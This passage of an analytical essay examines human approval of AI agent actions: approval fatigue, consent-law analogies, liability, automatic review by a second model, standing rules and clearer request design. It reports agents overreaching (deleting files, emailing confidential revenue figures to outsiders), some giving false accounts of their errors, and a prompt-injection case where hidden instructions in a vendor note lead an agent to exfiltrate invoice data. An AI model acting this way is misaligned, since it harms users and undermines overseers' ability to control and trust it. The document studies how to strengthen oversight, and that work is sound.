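The principal may have had full capacity and not understood the message. If so, she would have been just as confused if the agent had asked her to approve the same obscure command at nine o'clock, so the seventy-nine earlier requests didn't cause her confusion. She would need a plain description of the command rather than rest.

She may instead have understood the request but not answered freely. In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson told doctors to consider whether a patient means what she says or is only saying it "for a quiet life". Many people probably press "Allow" for a quiet life, but he was concerned with patients whose will another person had overborne. He noted that someone who is very tired finds such pressure harder to resist. A manager who threatens to dismiss slow reviewers could exert that kind of pressure. An agent that only waits for an answer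 exerts little, although one that rewords its request after every refusal might eventually wear her down.

Negligence is a simpler explanation. She was able to judge the request and knew that a deletion could be serious, but she didn't take the care a sensible person would have taken.

Finally, she may have chosen not to read the requests. In that case, she made the real decision earlier, when she decided to allow whatever the agent asked for that afternoon, and her later clicks only carried it out. Her capacity to make that earlier decision is therefore what matters. If she understood that the agent might delete something irreplaceable and still thought the time saved was worth the risk, she decided competently. Her decision may still have been negligent if the likely harm was much greater than the value of the time she saved.

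The programmer who told Salerno and colleagues about reading nothing under a three-hour deadline described this kind of choice, which may have been reasonable. Participants who had stopped caring may instead have been negligent, and those who felt swamped may have been truly overloaded. People may also describe a lapse as a choice afterwards because that is less embarrassing.

### Riskier requests later in the stream

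On the sliding-scale view, the principal needs more secure abilities to approve a dangerous request than a harmless one. Lord Donaldson adopted this view in *Re T*, and the judges in *Re MB* followed him. The 2005 Act's definition of incapacity contains no such scale, but it requires a person to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision.

If her ability declines as requests accumulate, she could be competent to answer one request but not the next. If we could score her ability from 0 to 100, it might start at 90 and fall by half a point with each request. She might need a score of 30 to let the agent read a folder and 70 to let it permanently delete one. She would be competent to approve both at first, but from the forty-second request onwards her score would be below 70, and she could competently approve only reading. If the agent asked to read the scans in its sixtieth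 request and to delete them in its sixty-first, her score would barely change, from 60.5 to 60, but only her approval to read them would be competent.

The example's numbers are invented, and its steady decline is the least certain part. The Swedish helpline nurses' ratings hardly changed over a shift, and response times to Vance and colleagues' score boxes soon levelled off. Both studies also measured what people did, not what they could have done if they had tried. If only the principal's effort declines, her score should stay at 90 all day, and she is still competent when she carelessly approves the deletion.

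The scale can matter even if a person's capacity never declines. A principal who reads code poorly might score 50 at any hour and be fit to approve a request to read a folder but not a request to delete one. Sending her fewer requests would not change her score.

### Who would decide instead?

Calling the principal incapable could do her more harm than losing a folder, because it gives other people a reason to decide for her. Gatehouse Chambers' *fancy having a judge in your living room* makes this objection to the courts' protection of vulnerable adults, arguing that if being at risk is a condition of life, everyone becomes a legitimate target for intervention. Nearly everyone who uses a computer is overloaded at times, so a company that found approval requests inconvenient could claim that its users were incapable of answering them and let its agents act without asking.

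Lord Justice Davis gave a similar warning in the case about the bullied parents. According to 39 Essex Chambers, he insisted that adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational, and that any intervention must be necessary and proportionate.

Defenders of situational incapacity can reply that the remedy is to change the situation and leave the decision with the principal. The Court of Appeal favoured such an approach, which it called "facilitative, rather than dictatorial". It suits approval requests because they can usually wait. A bleeding patient may need someone else to decide at once, but if the principal isn't fit to approve deleting the folder of scans, the decision can wait until morning and nobody has to make it for her. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* similarly requires anyone deciding for an incapable person to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and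 when.

This reply answers most of the objection. But the Court of Appeal refused to limit judges to giving people space to decide for themselves, and the barristers concede that it isn't always easy to tell helping from dictating. Someone who shortens the principal's queue has to choose which requests she never sees, and so makes some decisions she would otherwise have made.

The reply also makes the claim of incapacity less useful. An employer can shorten an approval queue without declaring anyone incapable, just as a hospital can remove pointless drug warnings without questioning its doctors' competence. The claim matters in practice mainly if it changes how much the principal's approval should count.

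### What the approval is worth

If the principal lacked capacity, her approval was invalid and the agent deleted the folder without permission. This could matter in a dispute over the lost records. The agent's maker might cite her click as proof that she accepted the risk. If she was working on an employer's database, the employer's customers might want to know who should compensate them.

In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson criticised the hospital's refusal form because its main purpose was to protect the hospital from legal action. He thought such forms would not provide even that protection if the patient couldn't understand them, nobody explained them, and her signature was the only evidence that she knew what she was signing. A log of approvals has the same weakness, because it proves little more than that someone clicked.

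As he described it, English medical law nevertheless sets a fairly low standard for valid consent. A patient must know in broad terms what the procedure is and what effect it will have. A doctor who fails to explain the risks may be negligent, but the consent is still valid. It may be invalid if the doctor misinformed the patient, even innocently, or withheld something she had asked about.

By analogy, a principal who knew that she was letting the agent permanently delete "old scans" gave valid permission, even if she didn't know that her tax records were among them. She might still complain that the message was poor. If the agent had told her that the folder contained only duplicates, the permission itself would be in doubt. If she never took in that the request was for a deletion, she probably didn't know even in broad terms what she was allowing, whether or not she had the capacity to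 find out. However, courts need not treat software like surgery, and a business that relies on a customer's click can reasonably want it to stand even if she was busy. If every hurried approval were invalid, people could also disown whichever ones turned out badly.

Whether an approval is valid doesn't settle who is to blame. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely, but we blame him for drinking before he drove. Similarly, a principal who starts six agents at once and insists on approving every step bears some responsibility for the overload, even if it leaves her unable to judge the requests.

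An employee whose manager expects eighty one-minute reviews an hour is in a different position. However conscientious she is, at least twenty requests an hour will not get a full review. She may still be at fault for missing the words "permanently delete", but the manager chose a workload that made a mistake like this likely. The company that designed the agent shares the blame if it displayed the deletion request in the same kind of box as dozens of harmless ones.

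Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers, the organisations that deploy agents, and users should share the work of oversight. They say it now falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any of the tools needed to do it well. They also argue that long use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their case is convincing for the employee with the impossible quota, who can't change how often the agent asks or what its messages contain, but weaker for someone who could easily have run fewer agents. Responsibility should depend on who could have changed the number, speed or wording of the requests, and often more than one person could.

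### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places part of this responsibility on the companies that make high-risk AI systems, requiring them to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene in, override or reverse what it does. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias.

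If a system sent eighty requests an hour and gave the approver only an "Allow" button, its maker would struggle to show that anyone could oversee it effectively. But Article 14 doesn't set a maximum number of requests or a minimum time for each. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules on oversight barely address whether people can realistically meet such demands at each decision. Regulators have some room to ask that question because of the word "effectively", though they would need evidence such as a catch rate to answer it.

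The companies have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that frees space on a laptop would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 is unlikely to protect the principal's tax records even after those dates.

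## Sending people fewer requests

A company can send reviewers fewer requests by letting an agent take more actions without approval. In the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), this makes the agent safer, because tired reviewers miss dangers they would catch when fresh.

### How asking more can catch less

In Turan's model, a program called a guard gives every action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance that she refuses a dangerous action when she sees one:

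*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *load* − *C*))

Here *load* is the number of requests she has reviewed so far, and *C* is her capacity, the number she can review before her reliability starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action through her 25th review. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 0.5 at 50 reviews and its floor of 0.2 at 65.

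Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the reviewer wrongly approves it. Escalating more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed when everything is escalated |
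|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions judges about the last 60 at her lowest reliability. If she sees only 64 percent of them (80 actions), she judges only about 15 at that level. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but she reviews many of the other dangerous ones while she is still alert.

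This works only if the guard can distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones to some extent. Even at her worst, the reviewer has a 20 percent chance of catching a dangerous action she reviews, but she has no chance of catching one that skips review. If the guard dropped requests at random, she would therefore catch more dangerous actions, on average, by reviewing every request.

The result comes from a simulation with an assumed curve, and Turan did not test any reviewers. Turan also chose mostly hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, a far higher share than an ordinary stream of requests is likely to contain. The simulated reviewer never recovers, however long she rests, whereas the people in Vance and colleagues' experiments regained part of their attention overnight.

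The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. In Anthropic's study of professional testers, people caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan concedes that the assumption is optimistic and claims only that the general shape of the result is right. This is fair, because multiplying every value of *r* by the same number doesn't change the best escalation rate. But lower values make the benefit of choosing that rate much smaller. If a fresh reviewer with a capacity of 25 caught 17 percent instead of 100, choosing the best rate would reduce missed danger only from about 93 percent to 90.

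Sending fewer requests could also help in a way the model leaves out, by making dangerous requests a larger share of those that remain. Suppose 2 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a filter removes 90 percent of the harmless ones. The principal then gets about 102 requests, and 2 percent of them are dangerous instead of 0.2 percent, so reading each one is worth about ten times as much to her.

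People who want a harmful action approved can deliberately exploit a reviewer's limited attention, which is another reason not to use it up on harmless requests.

### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

Doctors override most alerts, so hospitals have tried sending fewer. The best evidence that this helps patients comes from intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review, describes a trial of 9,887 patients at several centres, in which doctors received only the interaction alerts that were highly relevant in intensive care. Patients received 12 to 14 percent fewer high-risk drug combinations and spent less time in intensive care. Staff also properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations that doctors still prescribed.

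*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for what appears to be the same trial. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to the new alerts at different times and in random order. Researchers can then compare each unit with its own past and with units that haven't switched yet, so they are less likely to mistake a general improvement in care for an effect of the alerts.

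The trial is encouraging because doctors who received fewer kinds of warning avoided more of the dangerous combinations, but not necessarily because they were less tired. They may have trusted the alerts more once the irrelevant ones were gone, or had more time for each. Dangerous combinations also don't always injure patients, and many things besides drug alerts affect how long a patient stays in intensive care.

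Other evidence that screening alerts raises acceptance is suggestive at best. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices where drug interaction alerts had already been screened to remove unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40 percent of the 24,849 alerts that remained, while the median clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted almost no drug alerts. But the two studies covered different clinicians using different software, so screening may explain only part of the difference.

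Keeping only the alerts with the highest severity rating isn't always enough. In the study *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 "very severe" alerts from 2019 to 2021. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused almost half of the alerts. The software searched for interacting drugs over too long a period and ignored details such as a patient's heart tracings, so it often warned about combinations that posed little danger to that patient.

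An agent's approval requests could have the same problem. "Permanently delete" is a severe type of command, but agents permanently delete temporary files all the time. If every such command triggers a "high risk" request, the principal will soon learn that those requests are nearly always harmless too.

Alerts seem to work better when they are few and specific. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a systematic review of alerts in pharmacies, includes a study of an alert for eight dangerous pairs of drugs. After it was introduced, pharmacies dispensed those pairs 31 percent less often (14.7 times per 10,000 prescriptions, down from 21.3). In a randomised trial of alerts based on laboratory results, 33 percent of prescriptions for the target drugs were inappropriate with the alerts, compared with 49 percent without them. Both studies added alerts, so they show that people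 heed well-chosen ones but don't show whether removing other alerts makes people heed them more.

Hospitals can also have someone else read alerts before doctors do. *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)* describes a programme in which pharmacists checked 39,481 alerts and considered only 8 percent clinically relevant. Such screening can spare doctors many interruptions, but the pharmacists must still read every alert, and they too may tire or come to expect false alarms.

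Deciding which alerts to remove altogether is harder. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* projects that refining 14 alerts and switching off four would eliminate 32 percent of the irrelevant alerts at the hospital it studied, leaving about two-thirds in place.

A hospital could go further and remove every alert that rarely leads to action. According to *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. But doctors were already managing many of the other interactions, for example by monitoring the patient, and the study suggests that the alerts may have taught them to. If so, removing the alerts could gradually undo the good practice that makes them look unnecessary.

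Companies that make agents also can't tell from a log which approvals were careful. If a company removed every request its users always approve, it could remove the ones they were approving without checking.

### Letting a model decide

A second AI model can do the pharmacists' job for an agent's requests. Anthropic describes how this automatic review works in Claude Code:

1. Actions that only read or search files run immediately, as do actions that the user's narrower standing rules allow.
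2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because programmers can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the reviewing model.

The reviewing model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It judges whether an action could do serious damage and whether the user authorised it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" hasn't clearly authorised it to delete copies of a project on a shared server. If the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

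Anthropic's tests in March 2026 measured both kinds of error.

| Test | Quick decision alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 invented actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system much less obstructive, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Human reviewers also obstruct less and miss more dangerous actions when they require stronger evidence of danger before blocking something.

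The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant figure for users, but it is imprecise. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The test included only actions that an Anthropic employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have treated a request to tidy up some work, or approval of a similar action earlier, as permission for something much more drastic. Similarly, in the case of the principal's tax records, a reviewer has to decide whether her request to free some disk space covers permanently deleting a folder she never mentioned.

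If 2 in every 1,000 actions were dangerous, a system with these error rates would block about 1.7 of them, along with about four harmless actions. Most blocks would therefore be mistakes, but they would usually do little harm because the agent can try something else.

The company could instead ask the principal about each blocked action. She would get fewer than six requests per 1,000 actions, nearly a third of them dangerous, which should hold her attention far better than 1,000 requests would. But this can't make the agent safer than blocking alone, because she would never see the dangerous actions that the model missed and could approve some that it caught by mistake. Her answers would mainly allow harmless actions that the model had blocked.

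Automatic review caught far more dangerous commands than people did in the study of professional testers. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm less often with automatic review (2.4 percent) than with manual approval (6.3 percent). Automatic review had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

But these percentages cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automatic ones, perhaps because people leave the agent running longer when nothing interrupts it. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 6.3 per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 automatic ones, reversing the result. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differed this much, but the comparison can't rule it out.

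One advantage of automatic review is that engineers can improve it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, designed attacks on coding sessions to find weaknesses in the reviewing model. After Anthropic made changes in response, the model missed 7 percent of these attacks, down from 12 percent. Nobody has improved people's attention to approval requests by a comparable amount just by telling them what they missed.

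Even so, Anthropic concedes that automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Automatic review is an improvement for users who would otherwise turn requests off or approve them unread, and there are probably a great many of them.

### What the principal gives up

When a model decides, the principal loses the chance to use what only she knows. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder called "old scans". She may remember that it holds her only tax records, but the reviewing model can't check, because Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the contents of the files that the agent reads. Anthropic withholds those contents because an attacker could hide instructions in a file. The model may still block the deletion because she never authorised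 it, but if it thinks she did, the folder's contents won't affect its decision.

The user also loses track of what she has allowed. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that automatic approval wasn't always visible. They had set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to ensure it. An unwanted email draft does little harm, but a user who relies on that setting would reasonably but wrongly believe that she was deciding what the chatbot did.

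Codex's automatic review was more transparent. It was off by default, and users could turn it on or off at any time, but they couldn't limit it to particular tools. A user who wanted a model to approve file searches also had to let it decide about emails.

Her permission becomes less specific too. When she turns on automatic review, she authorises whatever the model later judges acceptable rather than a particular action, such as a deletion, and she may have only a vague idea of what that includes. If automatic review is the default, she may not have chosen it at all. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so many people who have never compared the alternatives will get it.

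These losses are real only if she would otherwise have used the opportunity. Someone who approves every request within a second isn't exercising control, so she gives up very little by letting a model decide. For a more careful person, the loss may grow over time, because people who stop making decisions can lose the skill. For this reason, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends keeping some decisions for people even when a model could make them. It also warns that a model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the system it judges, a particular concern when one company makes both.

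### Deciding in advance

Standing rules seem to avoid these problems because the principal sets them at a quiet moment and the software applies them however busy she is later. Yan's experiment tested this on 113 people, who each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

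People in the first group approved or refused each action themselves. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model allowed some | Standing rules |
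|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who approved every action took about eight seconds per request. The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach after Yan adjusted for the order of the actions, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1. Nineteen of the 35 people in that group had joined later without random assignment, but the gap was larger, at 25 points, when Yan left out the later recruits.

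The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide anything. People set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and only 10 to "allow". Participants therefore still received most of the overreach as ordinary requests, and they approved 66.8 percent of it, compared with 40.3 percent in the group asked to approve every action.

The rules that did settle actions were slightly protective, blocking 31 overreaching actions and allowing 15. If people in this group had answered their requests as the first group did, they would have stopped about 61 percent of the overreach, marginally more than the first group. So the weaker protection came from how they answered requests, but the experiment can't show why they answered differently. Perhaps having set rules made them feel the assistant was already under control. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in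 control is a poor guide to how well a system protects them.

This result also counts against the idea that fewer requests will make people more careful. The group with standing rules received about 40 percent fewer requests than the first group, and a larger share of them were overreach (52 percent instead of 39), yet people in that group refused less of the overreach. When the model removed eight harmless requests, people didn't do better either. But 18 requests are too few to overload most people, and overreach was common in every group. The experiment can't show what would happen if someone with eighty requests in an hour received ten instead.

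Some of the approvals probably weren't mistakes. In the group asked to approve every action, 88.2 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, but only 20.6 percent let it post publicly that they were travelling. About a third approved each of the other five overreaching actions. People clicking without reading would probably have approved all seven about equally often, so most participants evidently read at least some of the requests. Many may have wanted the assistant to call the airport, even though they hadn't asked it to.

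Preference doesn't explain everything, though. Before the simulated day, participants had said how the assistant should handle eight examples, some of which matched actions that came up later. People in the group with standing rules received 56 requests for overreaching actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may not have been paying attention.

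One reason to choose "ask" is that a single rule may have to cover very different actions. The rule for deletion applied to moving junk mail to the bin, deleting a duplicate itinerary and permanently deleting an old work record, so "never" would have blocked useful actions and "allow" would have permitted harmful ones. But people also chose "ask" where "never" would have worked. None of the tasks required access to private information, though participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for it while only 10 chose "never".

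Narrower rules might help. Yan suggests that software could notice when someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person and offer a rule covering only that recipient. For a reversible action, it could show a short countdown and then proceed unless the user cancels. The software could also show examples of the requests each rule would produce, so that people understand how much "ask" leaves undecided.

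Rules would also save more time over a longer period. Yan's figures imply that participants spent about 31 seconds setting their rules and then saved about 45 seconds over the day's 18 actions, so the net saving was small and statistically uncertain. If someone used the same rules for a year, the setup time would be negligible compared with the time saved.

### Asking only about consequential actions

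No existing system seems to combine low effort for the user with firm control. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and identified three common aims: little work for users, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. About half of the systems pursued each aim, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission.

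With the five commercial agents tested, users mostly had to choose between frequent requests and a reviewing model they could barely control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, for instance, asked about every action that needed permission and didn't let users approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a web browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser.

Many experts favour asking people to approve only actions with serious consequences. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people can't approve every action in a long task and recommend asking for approval at defined points, chosen by each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite guidance from Singapore's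 government that would require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has specified. They also report Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

This could greatly reduce the number of requests. By Anthropic's earlier estimate, 0.8 percent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would send the principal about eight requests per 1,000 actions, including the one about deleting her tax records. The estimate may not apply to an agent that cleans up disks, and some reversible actions also deserve a request, but the number would still be far below eighty an hour.

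Consequential actions are hard to identify reliably. Yan tested a language model that sorted an agent's tools into categories such as deleting and spending. A "never" rule based on its labels would have missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and mistakenly blocked 4 percent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised the mistaken blocks to 7 percent. Across repeated runs, the model labelled ten clear-cut tools consistently but gave five of the ten ambiguous ones different action labels.

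People don't fully agree on what is risky either. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Real users probably differ at least as much in how much risk they accept, so with one company-wide threshold, some will get too many requests and others too few.

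Even well-chosen requests can overwhelm a reviewer who oversees many agents. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many requests of each risk level a person reviews in a given period. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This is a sensible way to handle a growing queue, because it makes the agents wait instead of making the reviewer hurry.

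An organisation can test whether its limit on requests is low enough by inserting requests it knows to be bad and comparing the share that reviewers catch during normal work with the share they catch when they have plenty of time. If both shares are low and similar, the number of requests isn't the main problem, and reducing it further won't help much.

Bengio and colleagues would also let an agent earn more freedom by proving reliable, so that fewer of its actions need approval over time. This makes sense for common actions but is risky for rare ones. If 2 in 1,000 of an agent's requests are dangerous, there is about a 55 percent chance that none of 300 requests will be. An organisation that stopped requiring approval after those 300 requests would be relying on the same uneventful experience that leads people to stop reading requests. An agent's record of harmlessly deleting temporary files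 is therefore a poor reason to let it permanently delete personal folders without asking.

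## Making each request easier to judge

A principal who receives only ten requests a day and reads them all carefully can still approve a dangerous one if it leaves out the facts she needs to judge it.

### What the request leaves out

Coding agents usually show the user a command but not its effect. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets a set-up script do whatever its author wrote. A command that builds a project can also run code that an attacker has hidden in one of the project's components, and that code might read the user's login keys. Even if the user studied either command for ten minutes, she would not learn what it would do to her computer.

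Other requests describe a step accurately, but the harm comes from the whole sequence of steps. Hossain and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file breaks her instructions only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier. A full log of the agent's work would include that step, but she would have to find it and connect it with the request in front of her.

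### Rewriting the deletion request

An agent that wants to delete the principal's scans might show her the command `rm -rf ~/Documents/old_scans`. A programmer would recognise a permanent deletion, though many other people wouldn't, and nobody could tell from the command what the folder holds. A better request might read:

> Permanently delete the folder "old scans"?
>
> You will lose 212 files, including "tax return 2024.pdf". There are no other copies on this laptop.
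>
> You can't undo this. The files won't go to the bin.
>
> You asked: "Free up 20 GB of disk space." This folder takes up 1.4 GB.
>
> Keep it / Move it to another drive / Delete it permanently

She now knows what she would lose and that she couldn't get it back. Naming the tax return makes it hard to miss that the loss would be hers, and she can see she would be risking her records for 7 percent of the space she wanted. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting people distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach, so the request could add the option "Don't delete any of my documents".

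The software around the agent should supply these facts, because the model's account may be wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports, and in those where the agent's reaction was known, 68 percent had the agent carrying on as if nothing had happened and 11 percent had it giving a false account. Software can check the laptop for copies, but it can't detect a paper copy in her drawer.

For a program such as `setup.py`, the software can't reliably fill in these lines before the program runs. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets a program run but holds back its changes until the user accepts them, so the user can first review the files it changed or deleted. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage themselves in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so the files were safe only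 if the user spotted the problem in the final review.

Holding changes back can't unsend an email or undo a program's access to a password, so YoloFS prompts the user before allowing access to sensitive files. It also doesn't free disk space until the user accepts the deletions.

### Do clearer requests help people judge?

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each participant judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. The most developed version quoted those instructions, showed the exact action, explained its consequence given the earlier steps, and linked each claim to the recorded steps behind it. In the invoice request, participants read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. They then had to decide for themselves whether that was allowed.

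| What participants saw | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
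| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Participants approved fewer than half as many dangerous requests with the most developed version as with the short description. They also refused slightly more harmless ones, so they may have become warier, but wariness doesn't explain the whole improvement. Their ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones (*d′*) was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the short description, by a rough calculation from the pooled answers.

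Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced dangerous approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the effect could plausibly be anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with each layout.

Better requests also took about twice as long to judge. At the median speeds, eighty short descriptions would take the principal about 22 minutes and eighty of the most developed requests about 44. Participants judged only 12 requests, half of them dangerous, so the study can't show whether people would keep reading through a long day of harmless requests.

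A statement of consequences can also mislead people if it is incomplete. In a separate test, the program that tracks the agent's steps detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and flagged the other six as having too little evidence to judge. Someone who relied on its statement in one of the seven missed cases might feel safer than with no statement. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

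### Reusing an approval within limits

Clearer requests still interrupt people, but letting each approval cover more can reduce the interruptions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that reuses an approval while the agent stays within limits the user chose. For example, when an agent asks to search a folder of sales documents, the user can allow only that search or all searches in the folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's whole home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again.

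ConLeash compares each action with earlier approvals on four points: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and whether the action reads, changes or deletes anything. An ordinary "Always allow" button often checks only which tool the agent is using. If one tool can both list and delete files, a user who allows listing may unknowingly allow deletion too.

Sixteen people who use AI agents tried ConLeash on three recorded tasks and ordinary permission buttons on three others. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the ordinary buttons. Because of earlier approvals, 41.9 percent of the agent's actions ran without a new request. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

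In four of the six tasks, the agent overreached. In one, it sent a project update to the right people and then emailed confidential revenue figures to outsiders. Li and colleagues could have measured whether ConLeash helped people refuse more of these actions, but they don't report refusal rates for either version. Their results show that ConLeash can interrupt an agent when it goes beyond earlier permission, but the interruption protects the user only if she reads the request and refuses it.

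She may still see quite a few requests. In 50 real work sessions, developers' agents took 1,435 actions, and 291 of them went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of these, or five to six per session. Many were probably harmless, since an action can go beyond an earlier approval without being unwanted. Users could get used to these requests too.

The protection also depends on the limits people choose. If the principal allows deletions only in her downloads folder, ConLeash will prompt her before the agent deletes her scans, but it won't if she allows deletions anywhere in her documents. A tired person may pick the widest option to avoid interruptions, which is also why Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

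### Approving plans and checkpoints

People can also approve an agent's plan before the agent starts work. They seem to review plans fairly critically, since users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of them. But an agent usually writes its plan before it has seen everything it will act on. Someone could approve "Delete large files that nobody has opened for two years" without knowing that the files include tax records. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated a plan as an accurate description of what the agent would do, although the agent may depart from it.

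Checkpoints let the user inspect the work partway through. Too many waste her time, while too few let an early mistake spoil everything that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checkpoints where they minimise the total time the task is expected to take. For each possible checkpoint, it calculates

expected time = *C* + *P*₀ × *R* + Σ *Pₘ* × (*Dₘ* + *Fₘ* + *Aₘ* + *Rₘ*)

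- *C* is the time the user needs to check the result at that point.
- *P*₀ is the chance that every step since the last checkpoint was right, and *R* is the time the rest of the task then takes.
- *Pₘ* is the chance that the first mistake was at step *m*. The sum covers every step since the last checkpoint.
- If there was a mistake at step *m*, the user spends *Dₘ* finding it and *Fₘ* explaining the correction. The agent spends *Aₘ* redoing the work, and *Rₘ* is the time still needed after that.

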